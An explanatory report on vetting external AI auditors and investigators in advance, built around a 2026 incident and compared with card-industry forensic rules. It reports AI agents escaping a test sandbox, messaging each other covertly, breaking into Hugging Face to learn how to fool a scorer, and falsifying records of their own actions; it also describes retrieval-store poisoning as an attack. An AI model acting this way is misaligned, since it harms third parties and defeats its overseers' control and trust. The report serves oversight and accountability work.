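# Pre-qualifying external AI auditors and red-teamers before an incident

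## What it means to qualify an evaluator in advance

When an AI system causes serious harm, the company that built it holds most of the evidence about the cause. Explaining what happened without relying on the company's word requires an external evaluator, meaning a person or organisation outside the developer that audits, tests or investigates its AI systems. Somebody has to find that evaluator, check its competence and its ties to the company, sign a contract with it and give it access to systems that the company normally keeps closed. In pre-qualification, an authority, an industry body or a company does part of this work early by checking and approving evaluators for a kind of work before there is a particular job to do.

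Developers now typically use a new contract each time they show outsiders non-public information, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The public rarely sees the terms, and the developer can influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluator publishes. The United States also has no public investigator ready to step in. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the news site Common Dreams quoted two experts who said that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent.

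### Four kinds of outside work

Evaluation, audit, red-teaming and post-incident investigation are used to answer different questions, and skill at one is weak evidence of skill at another. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical case that helps illustrate the differences. A financial advisory firm uses an AI assistant built on another company's model. The assistant draws on a system prompt (instructions it receives with every request), a retrieval store (documents it can search) and the customer's history. It can also carry out transactions, subject to policy checks. Over several weeks it begins to steer clients toward a fraudulent product, and eventually it triggers an unauthorised transaction.

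An evaluation measures what a system can do or tends to do. Brundage and colleagues use the word for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems and the organisations that run them. An evaluator might measure how often the assistant gives unsuitable advice to a set of test clients. An audit checks whether a company, system or claim meets stated criteria, so an auditor would take the firm's rules on policy checks and look in the records for proof that the checks ran. Red-teaming looks for ways an adversary could make the system fail. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), in its report on AI accountability, describes it as outside researchers using adversarial tactics to stress-test a system. A red-teamer might plant a malicious document in the retrieval store and see whether the assistant follows its instructions.

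Investigators of an incident try to establish what happened on that occasion, why, and whether the remedy addresses the cause. The red-teamer can use a planted document to prove that an attack would work, but not that anyone carried it out in March. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that an investigator's findings must survive a challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contractual dispute, so the investigator must document custody of the evidence, which ordinary testing does not require.

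In July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, set out what an investigation of misbehaving AI agents should establish. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators should ask which models were involved, which safeguards were active and how the agent's reasoning developed. They should also ask whether the agent deceived people, whether copies of the model colluded, and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. The questions about causes are whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would work.

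Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat auditing as work done before deployment, while Brundage and colleagues also include reviews triggered by a serious incident. The wider usage is reasonable, since an audit firm may well have people who can do both. But it could lead someone drawing up a list of approved auditors to assume that a firm that has shown it can check records against a standard can also reconstruct a chain of causes from incomplete logs.

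### What each form of approval guarantees

Registration is entry on a public list after meeting stated conditions. How much a company or regulator can learn from it depends on those conditions, which may require an examination or little more than contact details and a declaration of independence. At the least, it provides a list of people to call. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States, registers audit firms, sets their standards, inspects their work and disciplines them for misconduct. The inspections and discipline give investors more reason to trust a registered firm than its entry on the list does.

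Certification is a statement by an outside body that a person, organisation or system meets a standard. It applies only to what the standard covers, at the time of the check. Security is an obvious thing to certify, because an evaluator may hold a developer's secrets, but a security check can go out of date quickly. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, in March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, so the incident is hardly an argument against METR, but a certificate issued to any evaluator in January would not reflect an attack in March.

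Accreditation is a formal finding by an authorised body that an organisation is competent to audit, test or certify others. Reuters (2026) reported in July on a bill from six members of the US House of Representatives that would require independent security audits of the most powerful AI models by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialty endorsements, as well as an oversight body that could revoke accreditation. The endorsements matter because an organisation accredited for security audits may have nobody who can trace an agent's behaviour back to its training data.

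NTIA warned that accreditation could shrink the supply of evaluators if the credentials are too stringent or too few bodies control them. The shorter the list, the more likely it is that everyone on it will be busy or have a conflict of interest when an evaluator is needed. Some organisations that responded to NTIA also doubted that formal independence rules achieve much, because companies can "capture" the auditors they pay.

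A standing agreement is a contract signed before any incident that fixes an evaluator's access, confidentiality, pay and right to publish. Unlike registration, certification and accreditation, it binds the developer. An accredited evaluator still has to negotiate access if it has no contract. A contract may let an evaluator start within a day even if no outside body has approved it, but then the public's only evidence that the evaluator is good is that the company chose it. Bad terms can also do harm; NTIA noted, for example, that nondisclosure agreements limit what red-teamers can share with the public.

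### From the incident to a published finding

Nine stages lie between an incident and a published independent finding. Pre-qualification bears on them very unevenly.

| Stage | What has to happen | What advance work can change |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the behaviour and traces it to an AI system | Nothing |
| Disclosure | The company tells the authorities, the people harmed or the public | Nothing |
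| Choice of investigator | The company or an authority picks someone with the right skills | Much: a list of vetted candidates exists |
| Conflict and security checks | The investigator shows that it is independent and can keep secrets | Part: general checks are complete, checks specific to the incident are not |
| Scope and terms | The parties settle questions, dates, systems, confidentiality and pay | Part: standard terms are ready, the scope still depends on the facts |
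| Access and data preparation | The company opens accounts and gathers records | Part: accounts and secure rooms can be ready |
| Analysis | The investigator reconstructs events and tests explanations | Little |
| Company review | The company corrects errors and asks for redactions | Part: a deadline and permitted grounds can be fixed |
| Publication | The investigator releases its findings | Part: the right to publish can be settled |

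An approving body can check for some conflicts of interest in advance by looking at an evaluator's shareholdings, recent employment and income from AI companies. The European Union's Digital Services Act already takes this approach to auditors of very large online platforms, whose independence depends partly on the services they sold to the platform in the preceding 12 months. The body cannot know in advance whether an evaluator will have tested the safeguard that later fails, and because there are few evaluators, some will have this conflict.

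Security checks transfer better from one job to the next. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list precautions that other industries use routinely: personnel screening, nondisclosure agreements, document rooms on the company's premises, and temporary accounts that expire automatically. They also note that these precautions take up the time of company staff, who may have no experience running them. A developer that has trained a liaison officer and tested its access arrangements before an incident will lose less time than one that starts afterward. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues add that agreed standards for evaluations can reduce the time spent negotiating terms.

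Scope is harder to settle in advance because nobody knows which systems an incident will involve. It is also where a developer can most influence the result. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI defined the dates in scope in the Hugging Face case. A standing agreement could at least state who decides the scope and whether the investigator may widen it if the evidence points to something outside it.

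METR acknowledges that the analysis in a full investigation may take weeks or months, although a narrower first inquiry could publish basic facts sooner. Even the developer may struggle to identify the cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI thought the cause might have been a combination of several training changes that had each looked beneficial. Approving an investigator beforehand would not have made the cause easier to find. If, for example, choosing and contracting an investigator takes two weeks and the analysis takes ten, approval in advance can save at most a sixth of the total time. Those two weeks are especially important, however, because they come at the start, when evidence is disappearing.

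Companies have a legitimate need to review an evaluator's draft report, but the review also gives them an opportunity to pressure the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without undue influence over the conclusions. They would let the public version omit sensitive details while the company's board, and in some cases regulators, receive the full report. Review terms written before anyone knows what the report contains are more likely to prevent undue influence than terms negotiated over a damaging draft.

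### Levels of access

An evaluator's access to a system is usually described as black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs to the system and observes its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal records. White-box access extends to the model's weights (the numerical values that training produces), the training data and full logs.

"Grey-box access" has more than one meaning. Charnock and colleagues, who write about testing models before release, use it for a limited view inside the model, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Dehghantanha and Homayoun, who write about investigations, use it for access to the records around the model (logs, prompts, retrieval stores and traces of the tools an agent used), without the weights. An evaluator whose contract specifies only "grey-box access" could therefore be given word probabilities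 when it needs records of tool calls.

Charnock and colleagues also distinguish access to the model from information about it and from the time allowed for evaluation. Evaluators often get days rather than weeks, which limits how much they can do with access to the weights. After an incident, METR's proposal would let investigators run every model involved, read complete transcripts or reconstruct the incident in its original environment, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. More thorough work would include ablation, in which researchers remove parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

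### Why delay destroys evidence

Investigators of ordinary computer crime follow an order of volatility: they collect the shortest-lived evidence first, starting with processor state and memory and ending with archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an equivalent for AI systems, running from the most fleeting evidence to the most durable:

1. Accelerator memory, the model's working state on the chip, which the next request may overwrite.
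2. The assembled context window, the full text presented to the model, which usually disappears with the request unless someone logs it.
3. Network and tool traffic in transit, recoverable only if capture was already running.
4. Host memory, which holds the running state of the serving and agent software.
5. Serving and inference logs, usually recoverable if they exist at all.
6. The retrieval store, which changes as people add, remove or re-index documents.
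7. Tool-call traces and the agent's stored memory, which survive where the software records them.
8. Model checkpoints and weights, stable but out of reach for anyone who does not hold them.
9. Training data and its history, the most stable layer and often the most revealing about tampering.

Evidence that lasts longer tends to be harder to obtain. Whoever is harmed first may have a few logs and transcripts, while the developer holds the weights and training data that could best explain the behaviour.

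In the invented case, three parties examine the same misbehaving assistant. The advisory firm has grey-box access. It freezes its retrieval store, exports its logs and finds that the suspicious entry does not reproduce the behaviour by itself and that the policy checks ran as configured. It can support a conclusion with medium confidence. The model's provider has white-box access and links the steering, with high confidence, to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data (data for further training for a particular purpose). A regulator with black-box access has only transcripts and the version names it was given, and then learns that the provider has already updated the model. The regulator can show a pattern of harmful behaviour but cannot say whether the cause lay in the model or in its inputs.

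These grades of confidence are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that their workflow has not yet been tested on a body of real investigations, and they caution that methods for tracing behaviour to training data give indications rather than automatic proof. The case also leaves out that the provider, which reaches the firmest conclusion, has the most to lose from it. Giving an outsider the same access as the provider would address that conflict of interest, but appointing the regulator's team a week earlier would help only if the team could secure the original model before the update.

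The value of a fast appointment depends on the layer of evidence. Accelerator memory and traffic in transit will be gone before even a well-prepared investigator arrives, unless the company was already recording them. Weights and training data can wait some weeks if the company keeps the version that was in use. Logs, retrieval stores, agent traces and the deployed configuration fall in between, and a fast appointment may determine what survives of them. For logs, Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, once it applies, will require high-risk systems to record events automatically.

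A standing agreement can also require the company to preserve records from the moment of detection, before anyone has chosen an investigator. Such a clause could follow Ezell and colleagues, who recommend that developers and companies that deploy agents keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and make them available to investigators on request. Digital fingerprints and timestamps can then show that nobody has altered the copies since, but not that the company copied everything that mattered. Brundage and colleagues call this the completeness problem, and an investigator who arrives later has to test for it with whatever access the contract allows.

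## The OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation of 2026

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI chose its outside investigators itself rather than from any list of accredited firms. Their work gives some idea of how long such an investigation takes without a pre-qualification scheme, and which weaknesses a scheme could have prevented.

The incident happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, the company had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products. It relied on a closed environment to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents found a way to exchange messages, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July 2026, broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. There they obtained credentials, some internal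 data and four private code repositories. They also gained control of parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. An unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model, accounted for a smaller part. According to OpenAI, the incident did not affect its customers' data.

### From recognition to agreement

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI, a customer, asked the next day whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems, but staff did not connect it with Hugging Face until 20 July. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, contacted Hugging Face about replacing them, and learned that it had already replaced two while dealing with its own attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental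 attack*, reconstructed the same sequence from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

On 28 July, METR published its proposal for investigating such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wanted companies to systematically log misbehaviour by agents and to let independent researchers lead the investigations of the worst cases, or at least review them in depth. METR argued that the Hugging Face attack was not a one-off. In May it had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions.

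METR, Redwood Research and OpenAI reached an agreement on 29 July, and the three investigators started work at OpenAI at 6:30 that evening. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, was under contract to METR.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since OpenAI made the connection |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in | 0 |
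| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | 1 |
| 28 July | METR publishes its proposal | 8 |
| 29 July | The parties agree on terms; the first visit begins | 9 |
| 31 July | The first visit ends | 11 |
| 5–6 August | Second visit | 16–17 |
| 15–16 August | Third visit | 26–27 |
| 19 August | The investigators submit their expanded report | 30 |
| 24 August | OpenAI returns its last redactions and edits | 35 |
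| 26 August | Both organisations' findings appear, alongside OpenAI's own report | 37 |

The agreement came nine days after OpenAI made the connection, and the investigation took another 28. Appointing a pre-qualified investigator immediately would have saved nine of those 37 days, or about 24%. The true saving would have been smaller, because OpenAI spent part of those nine days containing the agents. By 23 July it had shut down all work with the main model's family, apart from one version that it found later, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model. If a pre-qualified team had needed two days to arrive, the saving would have been seven days, or 19%.

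Nine days is probably also quick for an investigation without a scheme, because OpenAI had already worked with METR and Redwood. METR had run a pilot project on risk assessment with the company. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood had each placed a researcher inside OpenAI for a separate review of its monitoring system, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. The two researchers used OpenAI-issued devices that never left the building. When the parties agreed to investigate the incident, OpenAI had therefore been admitting people from both organisations for eight days and had working rules for what they could see.

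An evaluator unknown to OpenAI would have had to start from scratch, and nobody can say how long that would have taken. If it had taken four weeks, choosing and contracting the investigator would have accounted for half of a 56-day total. Pre-qualification would therefore have helped METR little, but it might have greatly helped a competent team that OpenAI had never met. A scheme might do more to widen the choice of investigators than to speed up the ones companies already know.

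### Where the other 28 days went

The investigators spent only six of the 28 days at OpenAI. Greenblatt gives dates for four rounds of comments by the company on successive drafts, and the waits for those comments add up to about ten days, roughly as long as it took to choose the investigators. The longest wait ran from the night of 7 August to 12 August. During that time, OpenAI also repeated one of the investigators' checks on a larger sample and collected more records for them.

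Getting the data took even longer. On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a detailed list of records that would make them more confident they had seen all the activity relevant to the attack. They offered to proceed without these records if the report could state what was missing. OpenAI accepted because preparing everything on the list would have taken much longer. Records close to what the investigators had described arrived on 15 August, 15 days after the first visit ended.

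A standing agreement could have specified which records OpenAI must be able to produce and how many days it had to comment on a draft. Those two clauses might have saved more time than a ready list of investigators, but some delay would have remained because OpenAI was still working out which agents had taken part.

The nine days before the agreement also mattered because OpenAI alone decided what to preserve. By 19 July the agents had gained enough control of the systems to alter the message board they had improvised. On 20 July OpenAI copied the board and began to rebuild the compromised systems. The investigators later had to rely on that copy. They found no sign that an agent had succeeded in altering the board, but they could not rule it out. They would have had the same doubt if they had arrived on 20 July, but they could have asked for other records before the rebuilding started.

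### Terms of the investigation

The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions. They could examine:

1. which models took part;
2. what instructions the agents had;
3. what the agents did, and in what order;
4. how the agents' reasoning developed;
5. whether the agents took steps to conceal their actions;
6. whether they collaborated;
7. whether the nature of the test contributed to the misbehaviour.

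The first six questions correspond closely to ones in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test contributed, and the investigators found that it did. The test's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and an agent with an impossible task tends to search widely for ways to cheat. The seventh question was worth asking, but the agreement left out METR's question about how the behaviour arose in training. These choices shifted the inquiry away from OpenAI's own training and toward a test that outsiders had built.

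| What METR proposed | What the investigators could do at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | Use GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Read complete transcripts or reconstruct the incident | Read about 1,300 transcripts by the third visit, all supplied by OpenAI |
| Interview staff | Speak in some depth with nine researchers |
| Trace the behaviour to its origins in training | Outside the scope |
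| Ask whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances | Outside the scope |
| Ask whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern | Outside the scope |
| Judge whether the planned remedy would work | Outside the scope |

The investigators' lack of access to the main model is the most serious gap, because that model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. Locking away a model that has just broken into another company is a sensible precaution, but OpenAI can reverse it, since the weights still exist in restricted storage. Appointing the investigators earlier would not have helped if OpenAI had still refused to let outsiders run the model. A secure environment for running it, with agreed rules for its use, would have been more useful, and a company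 can prepare one before any incident.

OpenAI set the scope as 26 June to 13 July. It gave 26 June as the first time a model obtained administrator access to the shared service behind the message board, and 13 July was the date of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Almost every transcript dated from 7 July or later, so press accounts often describe the scope as a single week. The scope excluded the earlier period, starting in May, when agents were already exchanging unsanctioned messages, and the later period, ending on 19 July, when they compromised more of OpenAI's infrastructure.

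On 27 June, within those dates, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to the same kind of cyber test and to agents using the shared service as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. The agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. METR and Redwood could make no finding on whether it could have responded earlier, because the agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation.

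### Pay, redactions and the working relationship

METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free credits for using OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth in six days. The credits paid for the analysis, not salaries, so they are a weaker conflict of interest than a fee, but they left the investigators dependent on OpenAI for their tools. OpenAI's safety filters for cyber content blocked some of the early work until the company gave the investigators a version of its models without them. OpenAI also raised the limit on how much text they could process, from 40 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute on the first visit to 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third. A standing agreement could set the budget, filters and processing limits beforehand. An evaluator with its own funds could also analyse the records with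 another company's model, if the developer allowed the data to be shared with that model.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. In return, it agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their engagement. The two sides tried to agree on wording to mark each redaction. The report opens with a statement by the investigators that, apart from the places they marked, OpenAI removed nothing important that they were unable to describe. OpenAI removed some context on how it had trained and used the main model. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the published version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others.

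The opening statement offered real protection, but METR did not always get one. The Straits Times reports that in the separate review of OpenAI's monitoring system, OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public received a broad summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what the company had redacted. The same organisations therefore did two jobs for the same company in the same weeks under different terms. Standard terms would have given the public the same protection in both.

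OpenAI's comments covered more than redactions, and in response the investigators corrected errors and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. In a footnote, Greenblatt writes that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that the investigators knew a damaging report might lead developers to keep outsiders away from the next serious incident. That concern affected their judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

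Declining a fee does not remove this conflict of interest, because METR could still lose access. Registration would not remove it either, as long as the company can choose any evaluator on the register. The pressure would be weaker if the evaluator had a contractual right to investigate the next incident too, or if a public authority could compel access. The admission gives readers reason to discount the wording where the investigators praise OpenAI or soften a criticism, since such a judgment call would have had the most effect there. It does not undermine the report's factual claims.

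### What each visit changed

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning, and about 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries, which arrived late on the last day. In the draft they submitted on 1 August, the investigators warned that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know exactly how OpenAI had assembled the data or how much was missing.

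On their second visit, the investigators learned that OpenAI had selected the transcripts, by then about 285, by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much of the activity the transcripts covered, they drew messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the moment when an agent wrote each one. They traced three of 15 sampled messages about the attack. OpenAI searched more closely and found six of the 15. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

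That result led to the third visit. OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen because they referred to the main message board within the relevant dates. Together with the earlier set, and allowing for overlap, the investigators had about 1,300. They drew a new sample of 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action, and nearly all of the rest to a particular agent. The sample has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, so their estimate that they held a little over 90% of the board's activity is sound but imprecise. The estimate does not cover the smaller number of messages that agents exchanged elsewhere.

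The fuller set changed both the investigators' findings and their confidence in them. They could now see which agents had written and read each message, and so reconstruct the order of the agents' joint projects. They found that agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. They also learned that a label they had taken for a project phase was the name of an agent.

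If METR and Redwood had published after the first visit, their report would have come out about three weeks sooner, but it would have relied on a minority of the relevant transcripts. Their later work was more reliable mainly because OpenAI gave them more complete data after they showed how much was missing. The original agreement did not promise them a second or third visit. A less skilled team might have accepted the first 285 transcripts as the whole record, which is a good reason for a pre-qualification scheme to test whether candidates can detect incomplete evidence.

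### Investigators who relied on AI agents

Most of the transcripts were very long, many running to millions of tokens, so the three investigators could read only selected parts. They gave most of the analysis to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, rated what they found and wrote summaries. The investigators then read the extracts the agents had picked out, along with some passages chosen at random or suggested by OpenAI's staff. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports the researchers' own warning that relying on the agents could weaken the investigation.

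Several of the errors are documented. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. In a third case, an agent summarised an episode in which stolen credentials were used to submit malicious code under a harmless description, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second agent review the episode, and it suggested the first had, if anything, overstated the concern. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk calls the AI analysis "very credulous" and says the reasoning of the agents under investigation often swayed it.

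GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have detected a lie. A human investigator from the same team as the suspects would fail any conflict-of-interest check. It is less clear whether a model should fail for the same reason, since two copies of a model have no shared career or income to protect. But they may share blind spots or tend to take each other's side. Repeating part of the analysis with an unrelated model would be one way to check, and a scheme could require it.

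Six days also left the investigators too little time to read the agents' output, which ran to well over a thousand pages. They ran 12 searches across the full set of transcripts, but did not have time to work through much of the final output from three of them. Those three covered large joint projects, how agents organised themselves into teams, and attempts to evade automated security checks. The investigators believe a competent human with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' mistakes, but they add that nobody could have done a similar investigation without AI in the days available.

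This affects how much confidence the best-known finding deserves. The Decoder and others had reported in July that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The evidence that they could produce the answers is strong, because one agent extracted a real answer and it matched. The evidence on motive is weaker. It comes from analysis agents that tagged the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. They marked 97 as interested in the scorer, but also marked 89 as looking for solutions or for records from a private dataset. When the analysis agents had to pick one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about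 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to separate.

The correction is still a good argument for outside investigation. Without it, the public would probably have gone on believing the simpler story. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report, unlike METR's, contains almost none of the models' reasoning verbatim. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI also left out the specific prompt it gave the agents.

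### The dispute over scope

Critics of the investigation object mainly to OpenAI's control over it. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI dictated the terms, confined the inquiry to the week of the attack and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) raises similar objections to OpenAI's later agreements with METR and three other evaluators. It also raises doubts about whether the Hugging Face report was a complete study, because the investigators had delegated so much of the work to AI.

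METR takes a more favourable view, writing that the exercise set "an excellent precedent" for independent investigation of such incidents. Its investigators started while OpenAI's own inquiry was still under way, received more than a thousand transcripts that OpenAI attested were unredacted, and found the company's researchers willing to answer questions. OpenAI did not have to give them any of this access, and it twice invited them back when they reported gaps.

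The return visits partly address the complaint about time but not the complaint about scope, where the critics have a stronger case. The excluded questions are the ones a regulator or another AI company would most need answered to judge the chance of a repeat. OpenAI's technical report covers the events from May onward and sets out a plan of action, but METR and Redwood did not see it before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. The investigation therefore gives the public no independent check on OpenAI's account of the weeks before and after the attack, or on whether the remedy is adequate.

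The case is a good precedent for letting investigators in early and publishing the terms they worked under, but a poor one for deciding what they may ask. A standing agreement could have kept questions about the training and the remedy within scope whatever the incident, because they arise after any serious failure.

### CrowdStrike's separate task

OpenAI had also been working with CrowdStrike, a cyber security company, since the early days of the response. In an update on 29 July, OpenAI (2026) said CrowdStrike was among the advisers helping to validate its understanding of what the models had done inside its own network and Hugging Face's, and of the effect on other organisations. It described a separate job for METR and Redwood, who were to assess the models' behaviour.

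This division makes technical sense. Security firms routinely establish which machines an intruder reached, but explaining why hundreds of AI agents joined an attack requires people who know how such models behave. CrowdStrike's role was to advise OpenAI, which lists it among the experts retained to assist its outside lawyers, whereas METR and Redwood published their own findings. METR's agreement excluded the extent of the security compromise, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's account of that part and its statement that CrowdStrike had helped validate the key findings.

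## Approved investigators and red-teamers in cyber security

The Payment Card Industry (PCI) Forensic Investigator programme is the closest working precedent for approving AI investigators before an incident. When payment card data is stolen, the card companies can insist that the investigating firm come from an approved list. The firm must report to the card companies as well as to its client, and they can reject its work. CrowdStrike's job, by contrast, was to advise OpenAI.

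The card companies once kept separate lists of investigators, so a shop whose breach affected several companies could face several sets of requirements. One shared list replaced the separate ones on 1 March 2011, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI Forensic Investigator FAQ*. The Council, which sets the industry's security standards, manages the list but takes no part in investigations. Each card company decides when a breach requires an investigation. ERMProtect (2026), a security firm on the list, says there are about 20 approved firms worldwide.

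### Getting on the list

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Qualification Requirements For PCI Forensic Investigators (PFIs)* (2019) sets out the entry conditions, though the Council has since revised parts of the document. Only a Qualified Security Assessor, a firm already approved to check companies against the industry's data security standard, can apply. A firm that loses its assessor approval automatically loses its PFI approval too. The Council reviews the applicant's documents, interviews key staff and charges a fee for each region where the firm wants to work.

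To show that it has done this work before, the firm submits two redacted investigation reports from the past 18 months, each about a breach that involved several connected machines, and names two clients it investigated in the past 12 months as references. It must also show that it has working relationships with the police units that handle computer crime in each region. It must be able to take malicious software apart and to capture a computer's memory before the contents disappear. The Council also wants proven methods for investigating theft of PINs, theft of magnetic-stripe data from shops, and attacks on online stores. The firm must carry at least $5 million of insurance against professional errors.

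Investigators need a recognised certificate in incident response or three years' experience. A firm must have at least one senior investigator per region with a relevant degree or five years' experience. The firm checks its investigators' backgrounds every year, and a serious criminal conviction disqualifies a candidate. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI Forensic Investigator Training* consists of a seven-hour introductory course and a more detailed one, each with an exam.

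These conditions do not include a proficiency test, in which candidates examine a system whose flaws the examiner already knows. The Council can ask investigators to demonstrate their skills, but it relies mainly on past reports. A reviewer can follow a report's reasoning and still may not see what the investigator missed. For example, a well-written report based only on METR and Redwood's first, incomplete transcripts could have looked competent.

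The firm must also have staff on call day and night, be able to send a team within 24 hours in an emergency, and start each investigation within five business days of signing the contract. This would be expensive for AI evaluators, because a small nonprofit cannot easily keep people idle in case of an incident. An authority that wants the same readiness from them may have to pay for it between incidents.

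### Staying on it

Approval lasts a year. To renew, a firm must pay its fees, prove that its staff have kept up their training, and receive satisfactory feedback from the companies it investigated and from the card companies. The PCI Security Standards Council warns that a place on the list shows only that a firm has met the requirements and is not an endorsement.

Under the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI Forensic Investigator (PFI) Program Guide* (2021), each affected card company gives feedback on the investigating firm after an investigation. It answers yes-or-no questions about timeliness and cooperation, accuracy and competence, ethics, and reporting. The Council averages the answers every quarter and grades the firm as satisfactory, needing improvement or unsatisfactory. A single unsatisfactory grade, or three "needs improvement" grades within a year, can put a firm into remediation.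 During remediation, the firm pays a fee, submits an improvement plan and continues to investigate under closer review.

The Council moves to revoke approval when a firm needs remediation more than twice in five years. It can also do so at once if the firm refuses to take part. A firm has 30 days to appeal, and if it loses, it cannot reapply for three years.

Scoring real cases is probably the programme's best feature. The people who grade a firm have read its reports, and a card company might notice a wrong conclusion if fraud continues after the investigator has declared the breach contained. However, several of the questions measure service, such as whether the firm was available for calls, so a prompt and courteous firm could score well even if it misidentified the cause. The method also needs enough cases to produce an average each quarter, and serious AI incidents that bring in outside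 investigators are still too rare for that.

### Independence from the client

Under the 2019 requirements, a firm may not investigate a company if, in the previous three years, it has assessed that company against the data security standard, scanned it for vulnerabilities as an approved vendor, or supplied it with an approved payment installation. Otherwise the firm might have to report that its own assessment had missed the weakness. It also may not investigate clients that use its products or services, with a few exceptions that help an investigation start quickly. Before any breach, the firm may prepare a contract, study the client's network plans, obtain site maps and entry passes, and join the client's incident exercises. The PCI Security Standards Council (2017) confirmed that a company may also keep an investigator on retainer if the firm still meets the independence rules.

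Visa's *What To Do If Compromised* (2026), in force since 25 June, is stricter. It excludes any firm that has provided the company with services in the past three years, such as consulting, security monitoring or a previous forensic investigation. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Can a PFI Company perform subsequent PFI investigations for the same entity?* makes repeat investigations depend on the circumstances. Under Visa's rule, a shop that suffers two breaches within three years needs a new investigator for the second if Visa requires an investigation. The new investigator has to learn the network from scratch, but has no reason to defend the first report.

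Visa's rule would have disqualified both METR and Redwood from the Hugging Face investigation, because each was reviewing OpenAI's monitoring system in the same weeks. A card company with 20 approved firms can exclude a few and still have others to choose from, but in AI the same rule might leave nobody to appoint. A narrower rule that barred evaluators only from investigating safeguards they had tested or recommended would keep the main protection and exclude fewer people.

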